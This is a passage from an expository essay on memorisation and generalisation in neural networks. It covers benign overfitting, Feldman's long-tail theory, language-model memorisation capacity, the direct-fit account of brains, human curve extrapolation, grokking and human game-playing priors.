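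The faint directions must also be faint enough in total, or they fit the real pattern along with the noise. In the ten-item example, λ = 1,000 would give w₀ = 8/1,010. The sign is still right, but the model would predict about 0.008 for new items when it should predict 1.

Bartlett and colleagues proved matching upper and lower limits, so for these linear models the conditions are close to exact. It is much less clear that ordinary networks meet them. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models, but Bartlett and colleagues note that even these violate one of the theorem's assumptions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that in linear regression the effect generally disappears when the true relationship isn't linear. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), theorists understand the effect far less well outside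 linear regression, even for linear classifiers. The theory proves that an exact fit can be harmless, but it doesn't establish why it is harmless in a network trained on photographs.

### Harmless on ordinary items, harmful under attack

An attacker can exploit the private feature that the model uses to fit a wrong label. In the ten-item example with λ = 1, the mislabelled item's private feature has a weight of −19/11. Adding slightly more than 8/19 (about 0.42) of that feature to a new item makes its score negative, so the model misclassifies it.

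Fainter features make this worse. With λ = 0.01, w₀ is about 0.80, but the private feature is so small that the model needs a weight of about −18 to fit the wrong label. An attacker can then fool it with a change of 0.045. If all ten labels had been correct, the attacker would have needed a change of about 1.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version of this for every classifier that fits noisy labels exactly. Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing only one class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every cluster contains at least one mislabelled example. When that happens, changing any new example by at most the width of its cluster can make the classifier get it wrong. The classifier can still be perfectly accurate on unaltered examples.

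One experiment used 4,000 training pictures, made by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, and then flipped some of the labels. With the noisiest pictures, there was a range over which flipping more labels sharply raised error under adversarial attack but left ordinary test error close to zero. Most of the successful adversarial examples ended up near mislabelled training pictures in the network's last hidden layer. Similarly, a network classified Nakkiran's black and white pictures robustly until it had fitted their wrong labels.

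*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds that fitting noise can make a model vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the true rule is robust, so the vulnerability comes from the fitted noise. But wrong labels can't fully explain adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise would make them, and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that the labelling mistakes people naturally make do less damage than random ones.

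Adversarial training makes a network less likely to fit odd labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST digits random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of which were random. But MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so about 8,000 labels must have been wrong, and the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted most of those.

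Adversarially trained networks also tend not to fit correctly labelled but unusual training pictures, such as those of a rare kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues think this is partly why such networks lose accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Tsipras and colleagues had attributed the loss to the networks not using non-robust features, and both causes could contribute.

### Why rare cases may need memorising

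The results so far suggest that a network can memorise and still generalise. Feldman (2019) goes further in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* and argues that a learner often needs to memorise to reach the best possible accuracy.

Photographs of birds include many of sparrows on feeders and a few of unusual species seen from below. There are so many kinds of unusual picture that together they make up a sizeable part of the data, which statisticians call a long tail. In a training set of n pictures, many of these kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all bird pictures, storing the label of its one example should improve accuracy on new pictures by about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, storing the label barely improves accuracy. The learner can't tell from one picture how rare its kind is, so it does best to store the label in either case.

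Feldman's theorem puts a price on leaving examples out:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner fails to fit).

Here τ is the average frequency of the kinds of picture that appear exactly once in the training set. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has n = 50,000 examples. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on those examples loses 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. That is large compared with the lowest possible error in this case, which is about 15%.

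The same argument applies to mislabelled pictures. If an odd picture is the only one of its kind, its label is still the learner's best guess for that kind, even though it may be wrong. If the data contains many similar pictures, their labels reveal the mistake, and memorising it can do harm.

To make this precise, Feldman defined the memorisation of training example i as the difference between two probabilities:

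mem(i) = P(the model gives i its label, if i was in the training set) − P(the model gives i its label, if i was left out).

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. A typical photograph of a cow scores close to 0, because the network would have labelled it correctly without training on it. A picture labelled at random scores about 0.9 if there are ten classes. Averaged over examples and training sets, the score equals the expected generalisation gap, so the Inception network in the table had an average score of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

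Feldman also points to networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result and so prevents the network from memorising individual labels. In one comparison, training this way lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The method also adds noise to training, so limited memorisation may not account for the whole drop.

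### Measuring memorisation in image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller collections, each time using a random 70% of the training pictures. For any picture, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This avoided the millions of training runs needed to retrain a network many times without each example in turn.

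About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The most strongly memorised pictures were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on one particular test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

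| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in those pairs | 33 (0.3%) | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test pictures that depend on only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Feldman's theory predicts this, because memorising a picture should mainly help the network classify others of the same rare kind.

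Some of the pairs are less interesting than the theory suggests. When the effect was above 40 points, the two pictures were nearly always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs, an accident of how people collected the data. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and those pairs mostly showed similar but separate scenes. The total benefit is also modest, at two or three percentage points. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory about once-seen examples applies to typical datasets.

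*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Shared patterns come first

A network usually learns what its examples have in common before it memorises their peculiarities, and the ten-item example shows why. With n items instead of ten, gradient descent on the average squared error learns the part of the labels that all the items share at a speed proportional to (n + λ)/n, and the part that differs between items at a speed proportional to λ/n. With ten items and λ = 0.01, it learns the shared part about 1,000 times faster. The model therefore gives the correct answer for the mislabelled item for a while, until it slowly fits the wrong label.

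The speed of learning the shared pattern is close to 1 for any large number of examples n, while the speed of memorising is inversely proportional to n. So adding data hardly changes the time needed to learn the pattern, but increases the time needed to memorise in proportion to n.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, follow the same pattern. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) describes two points in their training, one when the model starts to produce good new pictures and a later one when it starts to reproduce pictures from its training set. The time to reach the first point stays roughly fixed as the training set grows, while the time to reach the second grows in proportion to the number of pictures. With a large training set, developers therefore have plenty of time to stop training between the two. Beyond a certain amount of data, which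 depends on the model's size, the model can no longer memorise its training set at all.

Image classifiers also fit wrong labels late in training. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with noisy copies of an image of a 0 and an image of a 1, the network had fitted the correctly labelled images after 20 training steps but not the mislabelled ones. At that stage, it was harder to fool with adversarial attacks than later in training.

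### How many bits a language model can store

Memorisation is harder to define for language models, because a model that completes "2 + 2 =" with "4" may never have seen that line. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a program can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p(x) bits. The memorised amount is how many fewer bits the text takes with the trained model than with a reference model that captures the general patterns of the language but not this particular training set.

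A sequence of 64 symbols drawn at random from 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no general knowledge can shorten it. If a trained model can encode the sequence in only 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. Morris and colleagues trained small models on more and more such sequences until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the extra bits to memorise.

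When the researchers trained models on real text, memorisation rose until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the model came to rely on patterns that many texts share. They call this switch "grokking", though the word more often refers to a sudden improvement late in training. Double descent appeared at the same point, where the data began to exceed the model's capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits when small models memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found about 2 bits for a small set of weights added to an existing model, but describes its estimates as lower limits because training was short.

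Even at the highest of these figures, a large model could store only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text. This estimate assumes that measurements on models of at most 1.5 billion weights also hold for larger ones. Even with this limit, a model could still memorise particular passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times.

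### Is any of this special to deep learning?

Wilson argues that harmless exact fits aren't unique to neural networks, and that any model can reproduce them if it is flexible enough to fit everything and prefers simple solutions among those that fit. The evidence supports him on the basic effects. The ten-item model has eleven weights and no hidden layers. Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had already reproduced the random-label experiment with Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method.

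Still, deep networks learn their own features, whereas in the ten-item model someone has to supply the shared and private features in advance. This difference matters for memorisation. To test where a real network memorises, Feldman and Zhang took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, kept them fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random parts of the data. Only 38 training pictures counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. So nearly all the memorisation had happened in the learned features, which already placed odd examples next to ordinary ones of the same class.

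*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new pictures. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, because the networks had learned properties of the pictures themselves. Under other conditions it hurt performance, because the later layers had become too specialised.

Wilson's account leaves open why simple solutions might suit real data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons. The world itself might be simple, but they think this claim is too sweeping to explain much. A more modest answer is that people collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns for a learner to find. In the ten-item example, w₀ is useful only because nine of the ten labels agree.

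### Do people generalise because they forget?

People forget most of the individual cases they learn from. Hardly anyone could describe the first fifty cows they saw, but they easily recognise the next one. Gwern, who uses double descent in a theory of how brains learn, describes them as generalising well while "failing to memorize much data". One could speculate that people generalise because they forget, since a learner that can't store the cases would have to find the rule.

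Setting all the ten-item model's private weights to zero after training tests this. The model now gives the mislabelled item the correct answer, so it has forgotten the mistake, but its score for a new item is still 8/11, so forgetting has not improved its accuracy on new items. It has removed the weak spot that an attacker could use, so forgetting might help to explain why people resist adversarial changes. It would not explain why they recognise a cow on a beach, because if all the training photographs had green backgrounds, the grass would be a shared feature and the model would keep it.

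If Feldman is right, a learner that forgets rare cases will do worse on other rare cases. People do learn rare cases. A child who sees one picture of a platypus and hears its name can often name the next one. By Feldman's definition that is memorisation, because the child could not have guessed the name without that example. The child may forget where and when they saw the picture without forgetting the name. People also remember what they have seen better than the claim suggests, since they can recognise thousands of photographs after a single viewing.

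Large language models are a further problem for the claim. If they can store only a tiny fraction of what they read, they also forget most of it, yet many still fail when someone changes a detail in a familiar riddle. They remember the original riddle, so one could argue that they forget the wrong things, but then the explanation is what a learner keeps, not how much it forgets. Memorising and learning to generalise also don't have to compete. The blogger Goedecke describes an experiment in which a language model's memorisation rose smoothly throughout training, while its ability to generalise followed a different pattern.

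Prior knowledge seems a more promising explanation. Feldman's argument assumes that the learner can't tell a rare example from a mislabelled one, but a person often can. Someone who knows cats and dogs will see that a picture of a cat labelled "dog" is a mistake, and will accept an unfamiliar breed as a dog. They can remember both pictures without drawing the wrong conclusion from the mislabelled one. A network trained from scratch has only the labels to go by, and fits both.

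Researchers could test whether forgetting helps people generalise by teaching them to sort unfamiliar objects, with a few wrong labels among the examples, and testing separate groups immediately and after a week. If it does help, people should get better at sorting new objects as their memory of the examples fades, not just forget the wrong labels. Leaving out a different example for each group would also give a human version of Feldman's measure, which researchers could compare with the same measure for a network trained on the same objects.

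## Fitting a sine wave: the direct-fit account of networks and brains

A person who spots that a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" may have seen so many cats that any new one closely resembles some of the old ones, and may not be using any rules about cats. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks both generalise in this way. They call this direct fit, meaning that a very flexible model fits densely sampled data without explicitly representing the rules behind it. On this account, people are more robust mainly because their experience has been wider.

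In their argument, interpolation means predicting a case that lies among the training examples, not an exact fit.

### Three curves

In their main demonstration, Hasson and colleagues trained a network to predict the height of a sine curve, y, from the position, x, using 10,000 slightly noisy points with x between −5 and 5. The network had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units and one output. This gave it 300 + 90,000 + 90,000 + 300 = 180,600 weights, whereas the formula for the curve has one adjustable number.

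They then tested the network on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions lay almost exactly on the curve between −5 and 5 but were useless outside that range.

A learner can do well inside the range without knowing the formula. The training points are about 0.001 apart, and a sine curve changes by at most 0.001 over that distance, so the average of a few neighbouring points is a nearly perfect prediction. Outside the range, there are training points on only one side, and the prediction depends on the design of the network. Networks made of ReLU units, the most common kind, compute functions made of straight pieces, so beyond the last bend they continue in a straight line. Suppose such a network fitted y = sin x perfectly up to x = 5 and had no bends after that. At x = 15 it would predict about 1.9, but sin 15 is 0.65, and a sine never exceeds 1.

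The second demonstration used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one value at a time. It received 100 values covering one second of a wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but never exactly 3 or 4. The network correctly continued new waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

In the third demonstration, the curve followed a sine only between −5 and 5. Hasson and colleagues generated the rest with a random walk, so no simple formula described the whole curve. They retrained the first network on 30,000 points from −15 to 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points in that range. Someone who worked out the sine rule from the middle section and applied it to the rest of the curve would have made wrong predictions there.

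The third curve illustrates that a rule helps outside the training data only if it still holds there. Nobody has such a rule for faces or speech. However, this test had no points outside the training range, so it provides no new evidence about extrapolation. All three demonstrations also used networks on very simple tasks, and applying the results to brains rests on argument rather than measurement.

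### From curves to brains

Hasson and colleagues argue that the brain gets more data than cognitive scientists have often assumed. A child hears several million words a year, and a person may see thousands of examples of an everyday category in the same time, each from many angles. Cognitive scientists have often reasoned that the brain must use rules because it gets too little data to manage without them. A child, for example, can produce endless new sentences after hearing a limited number, which looks like extrapolation. But if experience covers nearly everything a person will meet, almost every new case lies among old ones, and the brain can interpolate instead.

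The brain also has enough adjustable connections for this kind of learning. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains roughly 50,000 neurons with about 6,000 connections each, or 300 million in all, and the whole brain has more than 100 trillion. This makes it heavily overparameterised by the usual standards.

A flexible model can still fail, as networks do when they memorise random labels. Hasson and colleagues give five conditions for success:

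1. The world has a stable structure. Recognising people would be much harder if they swapped noses from time to time.
2. The learner samples that world densely and widely. A model that has seen faces only from the front will do badly on profiles.
3. The model has enough adjustable numbers to represent many dimensions of the data at once.
4. The training goal picks out useful distinctions. One could sort faces by the length of their eyelashes, but it would rarely help anybody.
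5. Something keeps the model from fitting noise wildly, such as a penalty on large weights. In animals, the genome may do part of this work by limiting what the brain can easily learn.

Their main example is FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015 with 22 layers and 140 million weights. It turns a picture of 145,200 colour values into a list of 128 numbers, f(x). Training compares a picture a with another picture p of the same person and a picture n of someone else, and lowers

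max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m).

This is zero once the stranger's picture is further away than the other picture of the same person by a margin m. The network was trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, without being told about features such as noses. It was then 95 to 99% accurate on standard tests, which included people it had never trained on.

According to Hasson and colleagues, the same network would do badly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. People show a similar weakness, known as the other-race effect. People know only about 5,000 faces, and Hasson and colleagues predict that a network trained on a few million pictures of 5,000 people would perform much as people do. This would be a good test of the theory because the network and people would have similar experience, but the paper includes no such experiment.

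### Rules as by-products

If researchers looked inside the first network, they might find something that resembles a sine. Hasson and colleagues say this would be a by-product, because the experimenters put the sine into the data and the network does not use it to extrapolate. They think neuroscientists make a similar mistake when they show an animal stripes that differ only in width, find neurons that respond to width, and conclude that the brain's code is built from such simple variables.

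They compare this with evolution. Natural selection produced wings without any understanding of flight, by varying organisms and keeping what worked. Learning, as they see it, works in a similar way:

| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| Many varied offspring | Many varied examples |
| Genes preserve adaptations | Connections preserve what was learned |
| The genetic code can describe very diverse organisms | A large network can represent very diverse data |
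| Selection removes what fits badly | The training goal corrects what fits badly |
| Repetition over generations | Repetition over examples |

An animal outside its habitat may die, much as the network fails beyond x = 5. The analogy makes it plausible that a process without foresight can produce competent behaviour. It can't show that the brain learns this way, because such a process could also produce a brain that looks for rules.

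Evolution also complicates the claim about experience. It shaped the eye and much of the brain's wiring, so people inherit some of the results of their ancestors' experience. Hasson and colleagues accept this, but see little need for inborn knowledge of specific subjects such as grammar. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* takes a similar view of vision, and reports simulations in which direct fit was a workable way to learn to see.

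### What the account says about robustness

On the direct-fit account, a change is harmless if the learner's experience covers it. This is consistent with the gains from larger training sets, and with the results from the networks that were trained on one distortion and beat people on it but failed on others. People have seen cows in fields, barns, fog and cartoons, so a cow on a beach is not far from what they know.

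The direct-fit account explains less well why people tolerate heavy pixel noise, which few have practised on. A defender could say that dark rooms and snowy television screens give people enough practice. But unless we can decide in advance which experiences count as similar, the account can explain any result.

Adversarial examples are a more serious difficulty, because each altered photograph is nearly identical to its original, which may even be a training picture. If networks simply gave a new picture the label of nearby ones, these should be the easiest cases. So "nearby" can't just mean having similar pixel values.

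### The limits for high-level thought

Hasson and colleagues do not claim that direct fit explains everything people do. In the last part of their paper, they use the common distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and often unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Recognising a face belongs to System 1, while inventing stories, developing mathematics and looking for laws that hold in situations nobody has encountered belong to System 2.

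They say such abilities "seem out of reach" for direct-fit models, and that artificial networks, unlike people, "fail miserably" when extrapolating across contexts. But they also think System 2 must grow out of System 1, because the brain has nothing else to build it from. They leave open how this happens and how far deliberate thought goes beyond the automatic kind.

This makes the theory more believable but also harder to test, since one can always attribute people's extrapolation to System 2. The experiments on how people continue curves are useful because they show in detail what human extrapolation looks like.

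### People continue curves beyond what they have seen

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) gave 108 students a task much like the sine demonstration. A bar on a screen showed the amount of an unknown substance, from 0 to 100. The students set the length of a second bar to predict how much arousal it would cause, from 0 to 250, and then saw the right answer. In the 200 training trials, the amounts were always between 30 and 70. The students then predicted 45 new cases without feedback, 15 inside the trained range and 15 on each side of it.

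For one group the relationship was a straight line, for another a curve that levels off, and for a third an arch:

y = 210 − (x − 50)² / 12.

Inside the trained range, students were off by 3.2 units on average, little more than the 2.4 units at the end of training. Their errors were larger outside that range, but they did extrapolate. In the arch group, the correct answers during training were all between about 177 and 210. A learner who repeated the answer for the nearest known case would keep answering 177 towards the ends of the scale. Only two of the 36 students did that at both ends. Another five did it at the high end only, and 29 gave lower and lower answers on both sides, as the arch requires.

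Unlike the sine network, then, people can extrapolate, even when nobody asks them to look for a pattern. In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 students only to learn each pair of values, and the results were nearly the same.

Most students had probably not found the formula for the arch, though. The arch falls almost to 0 at the ends of the scale, but the 29 students' answers there averaged 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line that continues the arch's slope from the edge of the trained range reaches 77 at both ends. On average, then, people did roughly what a ReLU network does past its last bend, where it continues in a straight line. DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of the task, and the best one stores individual pairs and draws a straight line from them only when it has to extrapolate. A few students, however, followed the arch closely. *Function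 estimation*, a later study of hand-drawn curves, describes the tendency to follow the curve or to repeat known values as a stable difference between people.

Straight-line extrapolation doesn't explain all of the students' answers. Those who trained on a straight line gave answers that were too low on both sides of the training range, although continuing the line would have been right.

The number of different training examples had no reliable effect on extrapolation. Students who saw only 8 distinct amounts, 25 times each, extrapolated about as well as those who saw 50 amounts, 4 times each. This is some evidence against the idea that people need dense sampling to generalise. But all the students saw the same range of amounts, and these curves are so smooth that 8 points are enough to show their shape.

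León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, came closer to the sine demonstration by including a wave. They showed 322 people 40 points from a line, a curve or a wave, then asked them to predict the next 40. One group saw a scatter plot on which the old points stayed visible, a second saw each point disappear after they answered, and a third worked with bars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 in the first group and 0.19 in each of the other two.

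Many people who could see the points continued the wave pattern, but not very accurately. León Villagrá and colleagues' regression implies an average error on the wave of about 0.16 with the points visible and 0.25 to 0.28 from memory. A flat line through the middle of the wave would have had an error of about 0.19.

These errors don't prove that people missed the pattern, because someone can know what kind of curve it is and still place it badly. A wave with the right height and spacing, but a quarter of a cycle out of step, would have an error of about 0.27, worse than the flat line's. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) makes the general point in its title.

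The comparison with the sine network is also unfair because that network had never seen any other curve, whereas every participant had seen lines, arches and waves before. When León Villagrá and colleagues' participants worked from memory on a line, their answers drifted towards y = x, even though the true line was less steep. They were evidently relying on prior expectations.

A defender of direct fit can use this, because the rest of a new wave may lie well within the experience of someone who has seen thousands of curves. Hasson and colleagues' recurrent network shows the same effect. It had trained on many waves of similar frequency, so at 3 cycles per second it could continue a wave past the part it had received, which the first network could not do. Continuing one wave is extrapolation in time but interpolation among waves. So I don't think human extrapolation of simple curves refutes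 direct fit. It does show that a theory about experience has to include experience with other tasks, and that a network trained from scratch on one task is the wrong comparison.

### What counts as lying between the examples

New photographs almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training photographs, which seems to contradict the direct-fit account.

Looking at a network's internal values instead of the pixels doesn't help much. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 internal values that a network trained on ImageNet uses to describe each picture. With 10 values, 90% of ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 values, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying pictures requires significant extrapolation in a space of 64 learned features.

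But the hull can give a strange result even in two dimensions. If a thousand training points are spaced around a circle, their hull is a polygon with a thousand corners, and a new point on the circle between two of them lies just outside it. By the strict definition, predicting that point is extrapolation, although it has a close neighbour on either side. A position on the circle is determined by a single number, the angle, and the new point's angle lies between those of two training points.

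Bonnasse-Gahot relied on this idea when he found most test pictures inside the hull. He trained a second network to compress the 128 values in the first network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then restore them, and he measured the hull in this smaller space. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the first network's accuracy, and more accurate networks needed fewer. With 16 numbers, only about half of the test pictures lay inside the hull. This let him compare the hull with distance to the nearest training picture, and he showed that distance matters more.

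Hasson and colleagues mean something close to this. They describe a network as placing a new example by its proximity to past ones in the space it has learned, and they never require the new example to be inside a hull. The geometric objection therefore refutes a careless version of their claim but not the one they intended.

One problem with the intended version is that dense sampling takes many examples even in a small space. If 50,000 pictures were spread evenly over eight dimensions, each dimension would have fewer than four, compared with 10,000 along the single dimension of the sine curve. Real pictures form clusters, so fewer may be enough, but then clustering rather than density would explain much of the generalisation.

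The definition is also close to circular. Training arranges the learned space so that pictures with the same label end up together, so a picture the network gets right will tend to be near others of its class, and its position there does little to explain why the network was right. A picture of a cow on a beach may end up close to the training pictures of camels. It would then count as interpolation, even though the network would label it wrongly. To predict failures, one would have to measure closeness in a space chosen before the test, perhaps one built from people's judgements of similarity.

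### Networks that find an exact rule

Some small networks memorise their training examples and then, much later, learn a rule that covers every case. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this effect and named it. The networks filled in tables for operations such as addition on a clock, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a clock with 97 hours, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

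They trained a network on half of the table for division on the 97-hour clock. It fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become almost perfect on it. Anyone who had stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the addition table for a clock with 113 hours. After training, the network placed each number on a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations. In symbols, it used a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, with k a whole number, and represented a and b by the sines and cosines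 of wa and wb. It then combined them with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and its matching formula for the sine. Finally, it scored every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the correct sum.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. But with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4.

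To check that the network depended on this method, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. With only those five, it did slightly better than it had with its full output.

The change was also less sudden than it looked. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It built the rotation method gradually between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its test score barely moved. Then it lost the memorised answers, and its test score rose sharply. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than a stored table. In this set-up the networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar pressure, though Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),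 a review, describes a common explanation of grokking in which the two solutions compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

This is evidence against the claim that rules inside a network are only by-products. Hasson and colleagues are right that the rule came from the data, since a table of random answers would not have produced it. But the network uses the rule to get its answers, and the rule applies to every pair of numbers, not just those near a training example. The numbers began as arbitrary symbols, so none were near each other until the network learned to arrange them in a circle.

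Grokking doesn't show that networks extrapolate, however. With 30% of the table used for training, each number appears in dozens of examples, and the test covers only the remaining combinations. The clock has only 113 hours, so the network can't be tested on numbers outside the table. It learned an exact rule for a closed set of numbers, whereas the sine network failed on inputs beyond its training range.

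Networks do not find every rule. Power and colleagues' networks only memorised their training examples for x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, even when given 95% of the table. Late generalisation by itself is also weak evidence that a model has discovered an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in much simpler methods, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on pictures, language and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. The evidence that Nanda and colleagues' network learned a rule comes from analysing its internal computations, which is much harder to do for a large model.

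### What proofs of open problems imply

Hasson and colleagues placed mathematics among the abilities that seemed out of reach for direct-fit models. That part of their paper is now out of date, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for years. Nobody had written down a proof of these statements, so the claim that a model "only interpolates" is false if it means that the model can give only answers close to ones it has already seen.

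The proofs are still compatible with a weaker claim, that each step interpolates. Children learning addition have only 200 cases to know, covering every pair of digits, with and without a carry. Someone who has memorised them all can add two 50-digit numbers that no one has added before. Every step is a familiar case, but the result is far from any example. A system that writes out a proof one step at a time could likewise reach a new theorem using only familiar steps.

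Long chains of steps need a way to catch mistakes, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Mathematics suits long chains because a person or a program can check each step and reject the bad ones. The sine network made one prediction in a single pass and had nothing to check it against.

This may partly explain how deliberate thought could grow out of direct fit, a question Hasson and colleagues left open. A system trained by fitting can go well beyond its examples if it can chain steps together and test them. But it may still lack the kind of robustness that matters for cows and X-rays. A model that can prove a hard theorem might still miss a changed detail in a familiar riddle, because it can give its first answer without checking it.

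Even the proofs might be interpolation in some suitable space of ideas, but no theorem could count against that claim unless we first fix how to measure closeness.

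## Learning new games and rules from little experience

The people in León Villagrá and colleagues' study had all seen waves before they were asked to continue one. Adults bring useful knowledge to almost any task, so when they learn one quickly, it is hard to tell whether they learn better than a network or know more at the start. Video games help to separate these two explanations because experimenters can change what a game looks like without changing what the player has to do.

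### A platform game with its cues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a small figure walks along platforms and climbs ladders, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, to pick up a key and reach a door. Participants knew only that they should finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 new people online for each.

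| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden: objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed: dangers look like treats, the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden: plain blocks as above, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Usable surfaces hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
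| Similarity hidden too: every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 | – |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | – |
| Meaning, objects, surfaces and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 |

Players worked out the goal from how the objects looked. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Being able to see where the objects were mattered even more. A plain block that stands out from the background is still worth visiting, but with the decoys, the objects no longer stood out.

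When all four visual cues were hidden, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably leaves out the people who quit, so it may understate how hard this version was. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game.

### What the players still knew

The learning program in the comparison started with no knowledge of games. It learned by reinforcement, trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. The game's only reward came at the end, so Dubey and colleagues chose a program with an added "curiosity" reward for exploring.

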